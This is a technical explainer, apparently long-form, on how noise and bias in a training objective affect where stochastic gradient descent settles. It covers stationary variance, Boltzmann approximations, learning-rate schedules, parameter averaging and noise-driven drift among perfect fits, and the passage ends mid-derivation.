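# Uncertain objectives in machine learning: how noise in the training objective shapes what training converges to

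## What does it mean for a training objective to be uncertain?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the function do a job well, by changing them in whatever way improves a score called the training objective. The intended objective is the score the designer would use if they could measure it without error. In practice the two differ. People mislabel photographs, raters disagree about which of two answers is better, a program that checks solutions accepts a wrong one, and a target that was right in spring can be out of date by autumn. An objective is uncertain when the score contains errors like these, and it then matters where training ends up after improving a faulty score for a long time.

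### Loss, reward and the downhill step

A loss is a score that training should lower, and a reward is one it should raise. Changing the sign turns one into the other, so most of what follows uses losses. In the most common setting, the designer has a set of examples, each with an input x and a target output y. A model with parameters θ produces the output f(θ, x). The squared loss on one example is ½(f − y)², so an output of 7 gives a loss of 2 when the target is 5. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. The training loss L(θ) is the average loss over all examples.

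The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over a large data set is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples at each step. The estimate is correct on average, but its error varies from batch to batch, and this variation is called sampling noise.

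Noise in the data need not change what training converges to. The survey *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) opens with a simple case, estimating an unknown quantity x* from noisy readings. If the loss for a guess x is (reading − x)², its expected value is (x* − x)² + σ², where σ² is the variance of the readings. The noise raises the expected loss by a fixed amount and leaves its lowest point at x*. SGD with a suitably shrinking learning rate then keeps a running average of the readings, so readings of 9, 12 and 9 give guesses of 9, 10.5 and 10.

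### An objective with an error in it

Suppose now that at step t training has access only to a faulty version of the loss,

Lₜ(θ) = L(θ) + eₜ(θ)

where the error eₜ may depend on the parameters. The update becomes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ) − η∇eₜ(θₜ)

Only the slope of the error appears in it. If eₜ is a random number that is the same for every θ, its slope is zero and the parameters follow exactly the path they would have followed without it. Someone could add 1,000 to the loss at every second step; the plotted loss would jump up and down and the trained model would come out identical. The squared loss shows both kinds of term side by side. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, study targets with a random error ξ, for which

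(f − y − ξ)² = (f − y)² − 2ξ(f − y) + ξ²

The last term is a constant, so it has no effect on training, but the middle term affects training because it contains f, which depends on the parameters.

This cancellation requires access to the gradient. Some methods can only evaluate the score, so they estimate its slope by comparing two nearby parameter settings. An offset that both values share drops out of the subtraction, as Avetisyan and colleagues note, while randomness in the slope generally remains. If each value has an independent error, the errors don't cancel, and dividing by the small gap between the settings magnifies them. For two settings 0.02 apart, with errors of typical size 0.1, the estimated slope is off by about 7. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs, has a related difficulty because human verdicts are not differentiable. A random offset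 common to all outputs doesn't change the average gradient in this case, but it can make individual estimates noisier.

Glukhov (2024), in *Permutative redundancy and uncertainty of the objective in deep learning*, states the problem explicitly in much the same form. He writes the objective near a solution as a bowl plus an error:

J(θ, D) = (θ − θ*(D))ᵀ H(D) (θ − θ*(D)) + ε(θ, D)

Here D is the data, θ*(D) is the bottom of the bowl, and H(D) is the Hessian matrix, which gives the curvature, or how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. An earlier formula that he cites puts the error inside the brackets, as a random displacement of the bottom. The error in the gradient then depends on the curvature, so there is very little error in flat directions. Glukhov puts the error outside the brackets to avoid assuming this. He also regards the usual assumption that errors average to zero as a convenience,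 since every real training run is finite.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and its main convergence result, that training at a fixed learning rate settles in a region around the minimum, restates earlier work. Its definition of uncertainty is broader than noise in the objective, because it includes sampling noise as one source. Its claim that the regions around many equivalent solutions merge in large networks is a conjecture. The equation is useful mainly because it leaves the shape of ε largely open, and everything depends on that shape.

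### Sampling noise and objective noise

Both kinds of noise disturb the gradient and may look the same in a plot of the loss, but they differ once a model fits its data. For the squared loss, the gradient on one example is (f − y)∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of the model's output. If the model fits every example exactly, f − y is always zero, so the gradient on any batch is zero and the model stops changing. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I* (Wojtowytsch, 2021) proves a more general version of this result. It also proves that when the slope of the output is bounded, the variance of the sampling noise is at most a constant times the loss, so the noise fades as the fit improves. Wojtowytsch concedes that a fixed bound on that slope is unrealistic for deep networks and offers a weaker one that grows with the parameters.

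If each training step uses a new target y + ξ, with a freshly drawn error ξ, the gradient is (f − y − ξ)∇f. At a perfect fit (f = y), this equals −ξ∇f, which is not zero unless ∇f = 0, meaning that small changes to the parameters no longer affect the output to first order. *Generalization Bounds for Label Noise Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives the full update for Gaussian errors as the ordinary SGD step plus the contribution of this noise term.

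A model with one parameter, f = θx, shows how an error in the targets can move training away from a perfect solution. Take two examples, x = 1 with target 2 and x = 2 with target 4. The value θ = 2 fits both, so the gradient there is zero for each example and for the pair. If the second target is raised by 0.5 for a single step, its gradient becomes (4 − 4.5) × 2 = −1, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameter to 2.1. Using all the data does not prevent this. If both targets are 0.5 too high, the average gradient over the full data set is −0.75. Over thousands of examples, independent errors would mostly average out, but an error shared by all of them, such as one caused by a bad rule in an automatic checker, would not.

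Shalova and colleagues work out the consequence for models with many zero-loss solutions. In the limit of small learning rates, their version of batch sampling leaves a model where it first reaches zero loss, at least on the two time scales they analyse. Redrawn label errors keep it moving along the set of solutions. The common textbook picture of SGD, an exact gradient plus Gaussian noise of constant strength, is therefore a poor guide to sampling noise, as Wojtowytsch also argues. In *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (2021), he finds that the two noise models favour flat solutions in different senses.

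Sampling noise disappears and leaves only objective noise when a model fits its training data exactly, but many models never do. Avetisyan and colleagues point out that having more parameters than observations makes an exact fit possible but doesn't guarantee it. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, and a language model sees the same opening words followed by many different continuations, so it cannot give each a probability of one. In such cases sampling noise persists too. The two can still be told apart by imagining that every training step uses all the data, since any error that would remain in the score is objective noise.

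### Kinds of error

How much harm an error does depends less on its size than on a few other properties, the first being whether it changes from one scoring to the next. Redrawn error changes each time, like the error of a wobbly bathroom scale, while fixed error stays the same, like a weight copied wrongly into a notebook. The literature uses "label noise" for both, which causes confusion. The review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the term for noise drawn independently at each iteration. *Stochastic Resetting Mitigates Latent Gradient Bias of SGD from Label Noise* (2024) uses it for wrong labels already in the data set, whose error is part of the average direction of the training steps, not of the random variation around it.

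In the two-example model, an error that is redrawn each time and averages zero leaves the best value at θ = 2. A permanent mistake that records the second target as 4.5 moves the best value to 2.2. With a second parameter, f = θx + c, the model can fit both targets exactly, including the wrong one, at θ = 2.5 and c = −0.5. The loss and gradient are then both zero, so the training record shows no sign of the mistake.

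An error may also average zero or be biased. A thermometer that reads sometimes a little high and sometimes a little low has errors that average zero, while one that hangs in the sun is biased because it tends to read high. If the target error ξ has average b, the expected squared loss is lowest at f = y + b, so the model learns the bias along with the target. A constant added to the loss instead of the target would not change what the model learns.

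The error's contribution to each training step has to average zero. An error that averages zero in the gradient can fail this condition, because many training programs clip gradients, capping any that are too large. Suppose the error in the gradient is +9 one time in ten and −1 otherwise. Its average is zero, but after a cap at 2 the average is −0.7, which pushes training steadily in one direction. Avetisyan and colleagues warn more generally that a fixed clipping threshold can shift the end point of training when the noise is lopsided.

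Whether an error is random or systematic is separate from whether it is biased. Given the correct score, random error does not depend on the input or the output, whereas systematic error does, and a model may learn to trigger it. Pupils can do nothing with an examiner's occasional slips in adding up marks, but they can practise their handwriting if an examiner gives extra marks for neatness. The second examiner might be fair on average, adding a mark to tidy scripts and taking one from untidy scripts. Such an error would still have a slope with respect to a model's parameters, because they determine how tidy its outputs are. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, mention labels that mark both a city and a forest as "forest", an error that depends on the input and would therefore count as systematic here. Using more data per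 step does little to fix systematic error. Avetisyan and colleagues state that, for methods that work from values of the score, larger batches cannot generally remove it. Random error is usually milder, although enough of it in an automatic checker can weaken the signal until the model has little to learn from.

Finally, the error may be constant or change over time. It is easy to correct for a clock that is always five minutes slow, but one that loses a minute a day needs repeated checking. The intended objective can change too. Gawlikowski and colleagues observe that plants look very different after rain and after a drought, so a model trained in one season may fail in the next. Glukhov adds that if conditions change faster than a model can update, even its best attainable strategy lags behind the best one available.

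### What training can converge to

In the simplest sense, converging means that the parameters approach a single point. The classical guarantee, which Wojtowytsch restates, covers convex losses (those shaped like a single bowl) and some others. It requires gradient estimates that are right on average, with bounded variance, and learning rates that shrink fast enough to suppress the noise but slowly enough for the parameters to reach the minimum. Rates proportional to 1/t qualify. The expected loss then approaches the minimum of whichever objective the gradients average to. If the errors are biased or fixed, the guarantee still holds, but training converges to the minimum of the wrong objective.

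If the learning rate is constant and the errors in the objective are redrawn during training, the parameters may never come to rest. However, the share of time they spend in each region can settle into a stationary distribution. Stopping the run then gives one draw from that distribution. Averaging the parameters is not certain to solve this problem because, as Glukhov notes, the performance of an average model need not equal the average performance of the models.

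In a third sense, training converges when the model's behaviour settles. A policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over outputs, and it can settle while the parameters keep changing, because different parameters can produce the same outputs. For example, the ten units of one layer can be reordered, along with their connections, in 3,628,800 ways without changing the function the network computes. A settled policy may also be a mixture, giving one answer 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. Some runs do not settle in any of these senses. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) gets better solutions by deliberately adding label noise, but cautions that too much can prevent convergence.

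An uncertain objective can have four effects, measured against the intended solution. The mildest is a spread, in which the parameters hover around that solution, as θ does around 2 when the errors are redrawn and average zero. A lower learning rate usually narrows the spread.

When many solutions fit equally well, the same harmless-looking errors can influence which one training converges to. If the model is f = abx, every pair of parameters with ab = 2 fits perfectly, and persistent noise can move training from one pair towards another. Shalova and colleagues build on the analysis in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021). The proofs concern fairly simple models. The theory in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) still covers only linear networks, and the paper leaves classification as an open challenge.

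A shift is more serious, because training settles on a solution that is worse under the intended objective, such as θ = 2.2 instead of 2. Reducing the learning rate does not correct the shift and only makes the parameters settle closer to 2.2. A run can have both a spread and a shift, with the parameters hovering around the wrong point.

The last effect is collapse, in which training ends in a degenerate model, such as a language model that gives one stock answer to every question. Glukhov does not discuss collapse, and his bowl-shaped objective hardly allows it, because the sides grow steeper with distance and their slope eventually exceeds that of any error with a bounded slope. Collapse becomes possible where the intended objective pulls the model back only weakly, or where the model's own outputs feed into the score that trains it.

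## Where does training settle when the objective fluctuates at every step?

If the errors in the objective are redrawn at every step and average zero, training with a constant learning rate leaves the parameters fluctuating around the minimum. The width of their spread depends on the learning rate, the size of the errors and the curvature of the objective. For one parameter, a short calculation gives the exact width.

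### The spread of a single parameter

Near a minimum, most smooth losses look like a parabola. Take L(θ) = ½λθ², which has its lowest point at θ = 0, curvature λ and gradient λθ. Let each step add to the gradient an independent error ξₜ with mean zero and variance s². The update is then

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(λθₜ + ξₜ) = (1 − ηλ)θₜ − ηξₜ

Each step multiplies the current distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ and adds a fresh displacement of variance η²s². The new error is independent of the current position, so the variances add:

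Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)²Vₜ + η²s²

The variance stops changing when a step removes as much of it as the noise adds. Writing V on both sides and solving gives

V = ηs² / (λ(2 − ηλ))

The formula holds for 0 < ηλ < 2. When ηλ is above 2, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the distance it started from, so the parameter diverges. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020) prove the general version in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* and point out that the errors need finite variance but don't have to be Gaussian. The values below are for s² = 1.

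| Learning rate η | Curvature λ | Variance V | Typical distance √V | Steps to settle, about 1/(ηλ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.23 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 10,000 |

Cutting the learning rate η tenfold reduces the variance about tenfold but the typical distance only about threefold, because the distance scales with √η. Seo (2026) gives an intuition for this scaling in *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD*. The parameter retains the effect of roughly the last 1/η errors, each of which moved it by an amount proportional to η. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of their number, which gives η × √(1/η) = √η.

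The parameter with low curvature fluctuates about ten times as widely at the same learning rate, because the slope that brings it back is a hundred times weaker. It also approaches the minimum slowly. At η = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, 90 per cent of the starting distance from the minimum remains after 1,000 steps, so many real runs stop before their flattest directions have reached a stationary spread.

A plot of the loss would show little of this, because the average excess loss, ½λV, is almost the same for both parameters. At η = 0.1 it is 0.026 for the sharp one and 0.025 for the flat one. The flat parameter moves much further from the minimum, but the same distance raises the loss much less than it would for the sharp one.

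For the model f = θx with targets 2 and 4 at x = 1 and x = 2, the loss has curvature 2.5. If both targets receive fresh, independent errors with standard deviation 0.5 at every step, the gradient noise has variance 0.31. When the model trains on both examples at each step with learning rate η = 0.1, θ fluctuates around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.085.

The spread is wider when each error tends to resemble the one before it. Seo's theorem covers bounded noise generated by a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose the error is +1 or −1 and changes sign with probability one quarter at each step. For small learning rates, the stationary variance is three times what independent errors of the same variance would produce, because runs of equal signs cancel less well. Something similar could happen if a strict rater marked all the morning's examples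 and a lenient one marked the afternoon's.

### Which directions spread most?

With many parameters, the Hessian H replaces λ, the covariance matrix C of the gradient noise replaces s², and the covariance matrix Σ of the parameters replaces V. Repeating the calculation gives Liu and colleagues' exact equation,

HΣ + ΣH − ηHΣH = ηC

and for small learning rates the third term is negligible, leaving HΣ + ΣH = ηC. If H and C have the same principal directions, the equation separates into one-parameter problems. A direction with curvature λᵢ and noise variance cᵢ has a stationary variance of about ηcᵢ/(2λᵢ).

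The shape of the spread depends on how the noise is distributed across directions. Noise of equal strength in every direction gives the parameters a variance proportional to 1/λᵢ, so they spread furthest along the flattest directions. Label errors redrawn at every step spread them equally along all curved directions. Near a perfect fit, an error ξ in one target contributes −ξ∇f to the gradient. If the errors are independent with variance σ² and each batch has B examples, the noise covariance C is σ²/B times the average of ∇f∇fᵀ. For squared loss, that average equals the Hessian H at a perfect fit, because the Hessian's other term contains the factor f − y, which is zero there. So C = (σ²/B)H, the curvature cancels, and the variance is ησ²/(2B) in every direction with some curvature. Nearly flat directions have only a weak restoring slope, but label errors also push the parameters only weakly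 along them. Along directions that change no output, both effects vanish to first order, leaving slower motion among the perfect fits.

The cancellation requires errors that are equal in size and independent across examples. An error shared by all examples pushes only along the average of their ∇f, and noisier labels for one kind of input widen the spread in the directions that control the model's outputs for that kind of input. Researchers often assume the same proportionality for sampling noise. *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (2020) recounts an earlier analysis that set C equal to H and obtained equal variance in all directions. Liu and colleagues call this type of approximation somewhat crude. The approximation fails for noiseless targets that the model fits exactly, because the sampling noise is then zero and the curvature is not.

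Glukhov concludes that the region around the optimum is the same size in every direction. This is true when the noise is proportional to the curvature, as with redrawn label error, but not for uncertain objectives in general, and his averaging argument doesn't establish it. He correctly observes that a parameter's position reflects an average over about 1/(ηλ) recent errors. The average includes more errors in flat directions, and he argues that this offsets the lower curvature. However, the position equals that average divided by the curvature λ. At η = 0.1, going from λ = 1 to λ = 0.01 lengthens the average from about 10 errors to about 1,000, which reduces its variance roughly a hundredfold, but dividing by λ raises the variance ten-thousandfold. The net effect is the hundredfold increase in the table. An earlier formula in his paper, for the radius of the region, also contains the factor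 1/√λ.

Measurements on a small language model fall between the two cases. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 6.6 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then started 50 independent runs from the same point and measured how far they drifted apart. Along the 20 sharpest directions, the variance levelled off at a value that barely depended on curvature and grew in proportion to the learning rate. In a smaller model, for which they could compute the full Hessian, the variance along the nearly flat directions kept growing throughout the measurements. The noise in these runs was sampling noise, since each run drew its own batches of fixed text, so the experiment supports the formula but does not test objective noise as such. Ignashin and colleagues also cite earlier work by Feng and Tu in which flatter directions fluctuated less,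 so the spread is evidently not always equal across directions.

### When does the spread have the Boltzmann form?

The position of a particle jostled by random collisions in a bowl follows a Boltzmann (or Gibbs) distribution. Its probability density at θ is proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), where L(θ) is the energy at θ and T is the temperature. If the parameters in training followed this distribution, with the loss as L, we could predict how often they visit any point from the loss and a single temperature.

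For small steps and noise of constant variance, a single parameter does settle into a Boltzmann distribution. The slope of the loss carries probability p(θ) towards the minimum at a rate L′p, and noise spreads it outwards at a rate −(ηs²/2)p′. In equilibrium these rates are equal, so p ∝ exp(−L/T) with T = ηs²/2. On the parabola this is a Gaussian with variance T/λ, which agrees with the small-step formula. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) obtains the same type of temperature for networks whose output doesn't change when their weights are scaled up. Under its assumptions, the stationary distribution minimises a free energy, the average loss minus T times the entropy, which is another way to characterise a Boltzmann distribution.

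The temperature depends on the learning rate η because the training algorithm multiplies the gradient noise by η. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) compares three ways the noise can scale with η when the loss is a parabola. If each step adds a random displacement of fixed variance, the excess loss grows without limit as η shrinks. In Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that adds random displacements with variance proportional to η, the excess loss tends to a fixed value. Gradient noise adds variance proportional to η², so the excess loss falls to zero.

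With two parameters, the Boltzmann form no longer holds if the noise differs between directions. Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 0.01. The points (1, 0) and (0, 10) both have a loss of 0.5, so a Boltzmann distribution gives them equal density. But if the noise covariance equals the Hessian and η = 0.1, the variance is 0.05 in both directions, and the densities at the two points, relative to the minimum, are about e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The distribution along each direction still has the Boltzmann form, but with a different temperature.

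*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that multiply the input by several matrices in turn. It splits the function to be learned into independent components, or modes, and derives a stationary distribution for each. The distribution is approximately Boltzmann with label noise and collapses to a single point without it. The derivation assumes that the layers stay aligned and balanced, though experiments without those conditions agreed qualitatively. The result applies to each mode separately and does not establish a common temperature for the whole network.

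Noise that varies with the parameters causes a further departure, which Leen and Moody, in *Weight Space Probability Densities in Stochastic Learning*, worked out in 1992. They studied a linear model trained on one example at a time, with a new random error in each target. At a distance v from the best parameter, the variance of a training step has a constant part from the label error and a part proportional to v² from the choice of example. The balance equation then needs s²(θ) inside the derivative, and its solution is

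p(θ) ∝ (1/s²(θ)) × exp(−(2/η) ∫ L′(θ)/s²(θ) dθ)

The negative logarithm of this density is, up to scale, what Leen and Moody call the effective potential. It rises less steeply than the loss far from the minimum, because the noise is stronger there. For Gaussian inputs of variance 1, label errors of variance 1 and η = 0.1, the density falls as (1 + 3v²)⁻⁴·³³, a power law. At v = 1, the density relative to its peak is about 50 times that of the Gaussian with variance 0.05. A histogram of 200,000 simulated values matched Leen and Moody's theory at a much lower learning rate, where the distribution is nearly Gaussian anyway.

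An effective potential usually doesn't exist in more than one dimension. It requires the noise and the average step to satisfy a condition that stops probability from circulating, and Leen and Moody note that learning algorithms generally violate this condition. The parameters can then keep drifting around the minimum in a preferred direction even after their distribution has stopped changing. Noise can also grow away from the minimum in nonlinear models. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) trained two image networks to convergence and found that the gradient noise grew roughly with the square of the distance from the end point.

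Large steps also make the Boltzmann approximation less accurate. For a parabola with curvature λ and step size η, *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) gives the ratio of the true variance to the Boltzmann variance as 1/(1 − ηλ/2). This ratio is about 1.05 at ηλ = 0.1, 2 at ηλ = 1 and 20 at ηλ = 1.9. Because it grows with λ, large steps inflate the variance more in sharp directions than in flat ones. This matters in practice because full-batch training often raises the largest curvature until ηλ is close to 2, a regime known as the edge of stability.

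Ignashin and colleagues identify the step at which the physical analogy goes wrong. A Brownian particle moves through a fixed landscape under outside forces, whereas a training step follows the exact slope of a landscape that has changed since the previous step. The curvature therefore fluctuates along with the slope. If it has mean λ and variance Γ, their one-parameter example gives

V = ηs² / (λ(2 − ηλ) − ηΓ)

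while the usual Langevin approximation lacks the ηλ inside the bracket. Take λ = 1, s² = 1 and Γ = 2, the values that Leen and Moody's example produces. At η = 0.5 the approximation predicts a variance of 0.5 and the true value is 1. At η = 0.8 it predicts a stable variance of 2, but the true variance grows without limit. The discrepancy vanishes as η shrinks, so the older theory remains sound for small steps. In the language-model experiment, the Langevin prediction fell further below the measured variance as the learning rate rose.

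Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, track only the mean and covariance of the parameters. Their equations retain the instability at λ = 2/η and show that fluctuating curvature lowers this threshold. They compared the predictions with 256 copies of a small network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. At low and moderate batch noise, the predicted total variance was within 10 per cent of the measured one. At higher noise, the prediction became less accurate as the distribution developed heavier tails. The test lasted only 200 steps, so it is better evidence of how the spread forms than of where it settles.

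*Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) confirms that the limiting distribution is generally non-Gaussian near minima flatter than a parabola. If the loss rises as θ⁴, the Boltzmann formula gives a typical distance from the minimum proportional to η^¼, so cutting the learning rate tenfold narrows the spread by a factor of only 1.8. For convex losses in one dimension, *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (2026) derives a Boltzmann limit that depends on two unproved conjectures. For whole networks, *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) described the general stationary distribution as unknown, with exact solutions under the true noise for only two minimal models. The 2026 work adds better approximations near a minimum but no general formula.

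When a loss has several separate valleys, it is harder to determine how often training visits each one. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) studies this problem using large-deviations theory, the mathematics of rare events. The long-run distribution may have little bearing on a finite run, because the time to cross between valleys grows roughly exponentially as the temperature falls.

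### Shrinking the learning rate

The classical guarantee that training converges to a point requires learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. Robbins and Monro gave the exact conditions in 1951. The rates must add up to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum, which limits the total variance that the noise adds. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfies both, since its sum grows without bound and its squares add up to about 1.64.

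Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, calculate the variance on the parabola when the learning rate at step t is η/(2 + tηλ). With η = 0.1, λ = 1 and s² = 1, the variance after 10,000 steps is 0.0001, compared with 0.053 at a constant rate, and it keeps falling as 1/t. They also restate a guarantee that, for any smooth loss with noise of bounded variance, a weighted average of the squared gradient tends to zero if the learning rate meets the two Robbins–Monro conditions. At a constant rate, the corresponding bound keeps a noise term proportional to η however long training runs.

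Reducing the learning rate has been proved to converge for parabolas and other convex losses, and there is a formal guarantee for general smooth losses, so Glukhov's statement that he knows of "neither general formal proof, nor guarantee of convergence" is too strong if taken literally. But the result for general smooth losses guarantees only that the gradient approaches zero over an infinite run, which can also happen at saddle points and poor local minima. His practical complaint that convergence can be slow is well founded. With a learning rate of 1/t at step t and a curvature of 0.01, about 87 per cent of the starting distance to the minimum remains after a million steps. Hu and colleagues' schedule avoids this on the parabola only because it uses the curvature λ, which nobody knows in advance for a large network and which differs in each direction.

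Some losses tolerate only limited noise. In *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems*, Cui, Jiang and Sontag (2025) prove that, for a broad class of losses, training enters and stays in a neighbourhood of the optimum with high probability, and that this neighbourhood shrinks as the noise decreases. For logistic regression, a standard classifier whose loss stops getting steeper far from its minimum, they prove this only when the noise covariance is small enough. Strong noise might overpower the pull back towards the minimum because the slope of the loss is bounded.

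### Averaging the parameters

Polyak and Ruppert independently proposed a different remedy around 1990: let the parameters continue to move and report their average. On the parabola, adding up n updates and dividing by ηλn shows why it works:

average θ = −(average ξ)/λ − (θₙ − θ₀)/(ηλn)

The last term becomes negligible as n grows, leaving an average of n independent errors with variance s²/(λ²n), regardless of the learning rate. For λ = 1, s² = 1 and 10,000 steps, the variance is again 0.0001, but the learning rate can stay constant. The classical version combines averaging with a learning rate that shrinks more slowly than 1/t. The average then reaches the best attainable long-run precision without knowledge of the curvature.

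Practitioners often use an exponential moving average (EMA) of the parameters, which gives recent values the most weight. Some of the spread remains because older values gradually lose their weight in the average. By Hu and colleagues' formula, an EMA that retains 99.9 per cent of its old value at each step cuts the variance by a factor of about 100 when λ = 1 and η = 0.1. With the same η and λ = 0.01, it only halves the variance, because the parameter moves so slowly that its last thousand values are similar.

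Averaging the parameters can also miss the minimum when the loss is asymmetric. Hu and colleagues prove this for a loss that rises less steeply to the right of its minimum than to the left, so noise carries the parameter further to the right. With their asymmetry constant at 0.5, η = 0.1 and s² = 1, the average settles near 0.013 instead of 0. The gradient errors average zero, so the offset comes from the shape of the loss and the size of the steps, and a smaller learning rate reduces it. Schmid and Murray describe the general mechanism, in which the mean of the parameters follows the loss plus a curvature penalty that grows with their spread.

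An average of parameters from different valleys can be useless. The model f = abx fits the target function 2x with (a, b) = (1, 2) and with (−1, −2), but the average, (0, 0), gives zero for every input. Glukhov's worry that an averaged network might not work at all is reasonable here. Averages along a single run usually stay in one region, where they can work well even at scale.

Hu and colleagues tested both remedies on a diffusion model with 675 million parameters, which learns to generate images by reconstructing them from versions with random noise added. Training draws new noise each time it uses an image, and the target depends on that noise, so this is a large-scale case of redrawn error in the target. The standard recipe combines a constant learning rate with EMA. Hu and colleagues branched off from one such run at five points, lowering the learning rate over 40,000 steps each time.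 Judged by a standard measure of distance between generated and real images, decay without EMA did not beat the standard recipe. Decay with EMA beat it at four of the five points and was slightly worse at the fifth.

A third method, Schedule-Free, keeps taking large steps while averaging over an ever longer stretch of the run. It reduced the distance from 9.21 to 9.05 after 400,000 steps and, on a larger sample of images, from 2.08 to 1.87 after 800,000. These gains are modest, and we don't know how much results would differ between training runs, because the measurements were repeated only with different generated images. Decay with EMA gave the steadiest parameters but not the best model. Lowering the learning rate steadies the parameters, but it also slows the correction of the model's remaining mistakes.

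### Heavy-tailed errors and biased ones

All of these variance formulas assume that the noise has finite variance, which, as Glukhov rightly says, nothing guarantees in practice. Heavy-tailed noise can produce extreme values often enough to make the variance infinite. A stationary distribution may still exist in that case. *A Nonlinear Time-Series Theory for Constant-step SGD with Momentum* (2026) simulates a one-parameter model whose curvature fluctuates with infinite variance, while the rest of the gradient noise is Gaussian. Runs from three different starting points ended with similar medians and 5th and 95th percentiles. The spread had settled, but its variance may not be meaningful, so percentiles describe it better.

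The two remedies work less well when gradient errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that the chance of an error larger than u falls as u⁻¹·⁵, so that the mean exists but the variance is infinite. Averaging 1,000 such errors reduces their typical size by a factor of about 10, compared with 32 for errors of finite variance. Robbins and Monro's condition on the squared learning rates is also no longer enough for the usual proof, which requires finite variance. If the tails are so heavy that even the mean does not exist, averaging may not reduce the error at all. Clipping large gradients makes the variance finite again, but it can introduce bias when the errors are asymmetric.

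Neither averaging nor a lower learning rate corrects a bias in the gradient. If the gradient errors average b instead of zero, the average step is zero where λθ + b = 0, where λ is the curvature and θ is the parameter. The parameter then fluctuates around −b/λ instead of the true minimum at 0. A bias of 0.1 shifts it by 0.1 when the curvature is 1 and by 10 when the curvature is 0.01.

In the model f = θx with targets 2 and 4, if the redrawn target errors average 0.5 and their standard deviation stays at 0.5, θ fluctuates around 2.3 at η = 0.1. Its mean squared distance from the intended value of 2 is 0.097, of which 0.007 comes from the spread of θ and 0.09 from the shift in its average. Shrinking the learning rate or averaging θ over a long run can remove only the 0.007.

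## Which of many perfect fits does persistent noise select?

A model with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the examples perfectly in infinitely many ways. Each example imposes one equation, so 40 examples and 100 parameters typically leave a 60-dimensional set of solutions. These solutions all have zero training loss but can behave very differently on new inputs. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* observes that most solutions that fit the training data do not generalise, meaning they do badly on data outside the training set.

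Redrawn target errors keep the parameters moving along this set. Each error pushes the parameters off the set, and the loss pulls them back, usually to a slightly different point. Over thousands of steps, these small shifts can add up to a steady drift.

In linear regression, the parameters don't drift from one perfect fit to another, because each training step moves them along the training inputs, and moving between perfect fits would require a step at right angles to all of those inputs. Noise in the targets therefore doesn't affect which perfect fit is selected, and training settles around the one closest to its starting point. Noise can select a solution only if the model is nonlinear in its parameters.

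### Two parameters and one noisy target

The smallest model that drifts has two parameters, x and y, and outputs their product. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, analyses it with a target of 1 and the loss

½(xy − 1 − ξ)²

Here ξ is a new Gaussian error at every step, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Any pair with xy = 1 fits the true target perfectly, so the perfect fits form a curve. Let ρ = xy − 1 − ξ be the noisy residual, the gap between the output and the target used at that step. With learning rate a, one step gives

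x⁺ = x − aρy and y⁺ = y − aρx

Adding these equations shows that the step multiplies x + y by 1 − aρ, and subtracting them shows that it multiplies x − y by 1 + aρ. Since x² − y² is the product of the sum and the difference,

(x⁺)² − (y⁺)² = (1 − a²ρ²)(x² − y²)

This identity is exact. Whether the error is positive or negative, one factor grows and the other shrinks by the same percentage, so their product falls slightly. For example, 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

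The imbalance between the two parameters is x² − y². At a perfect fit, the loss is flat along the curve and has curvature x² + y² across it. This curvature is lowest, at 2, when the parameters are equal, so reducing the imbalance gives a flatter fit.

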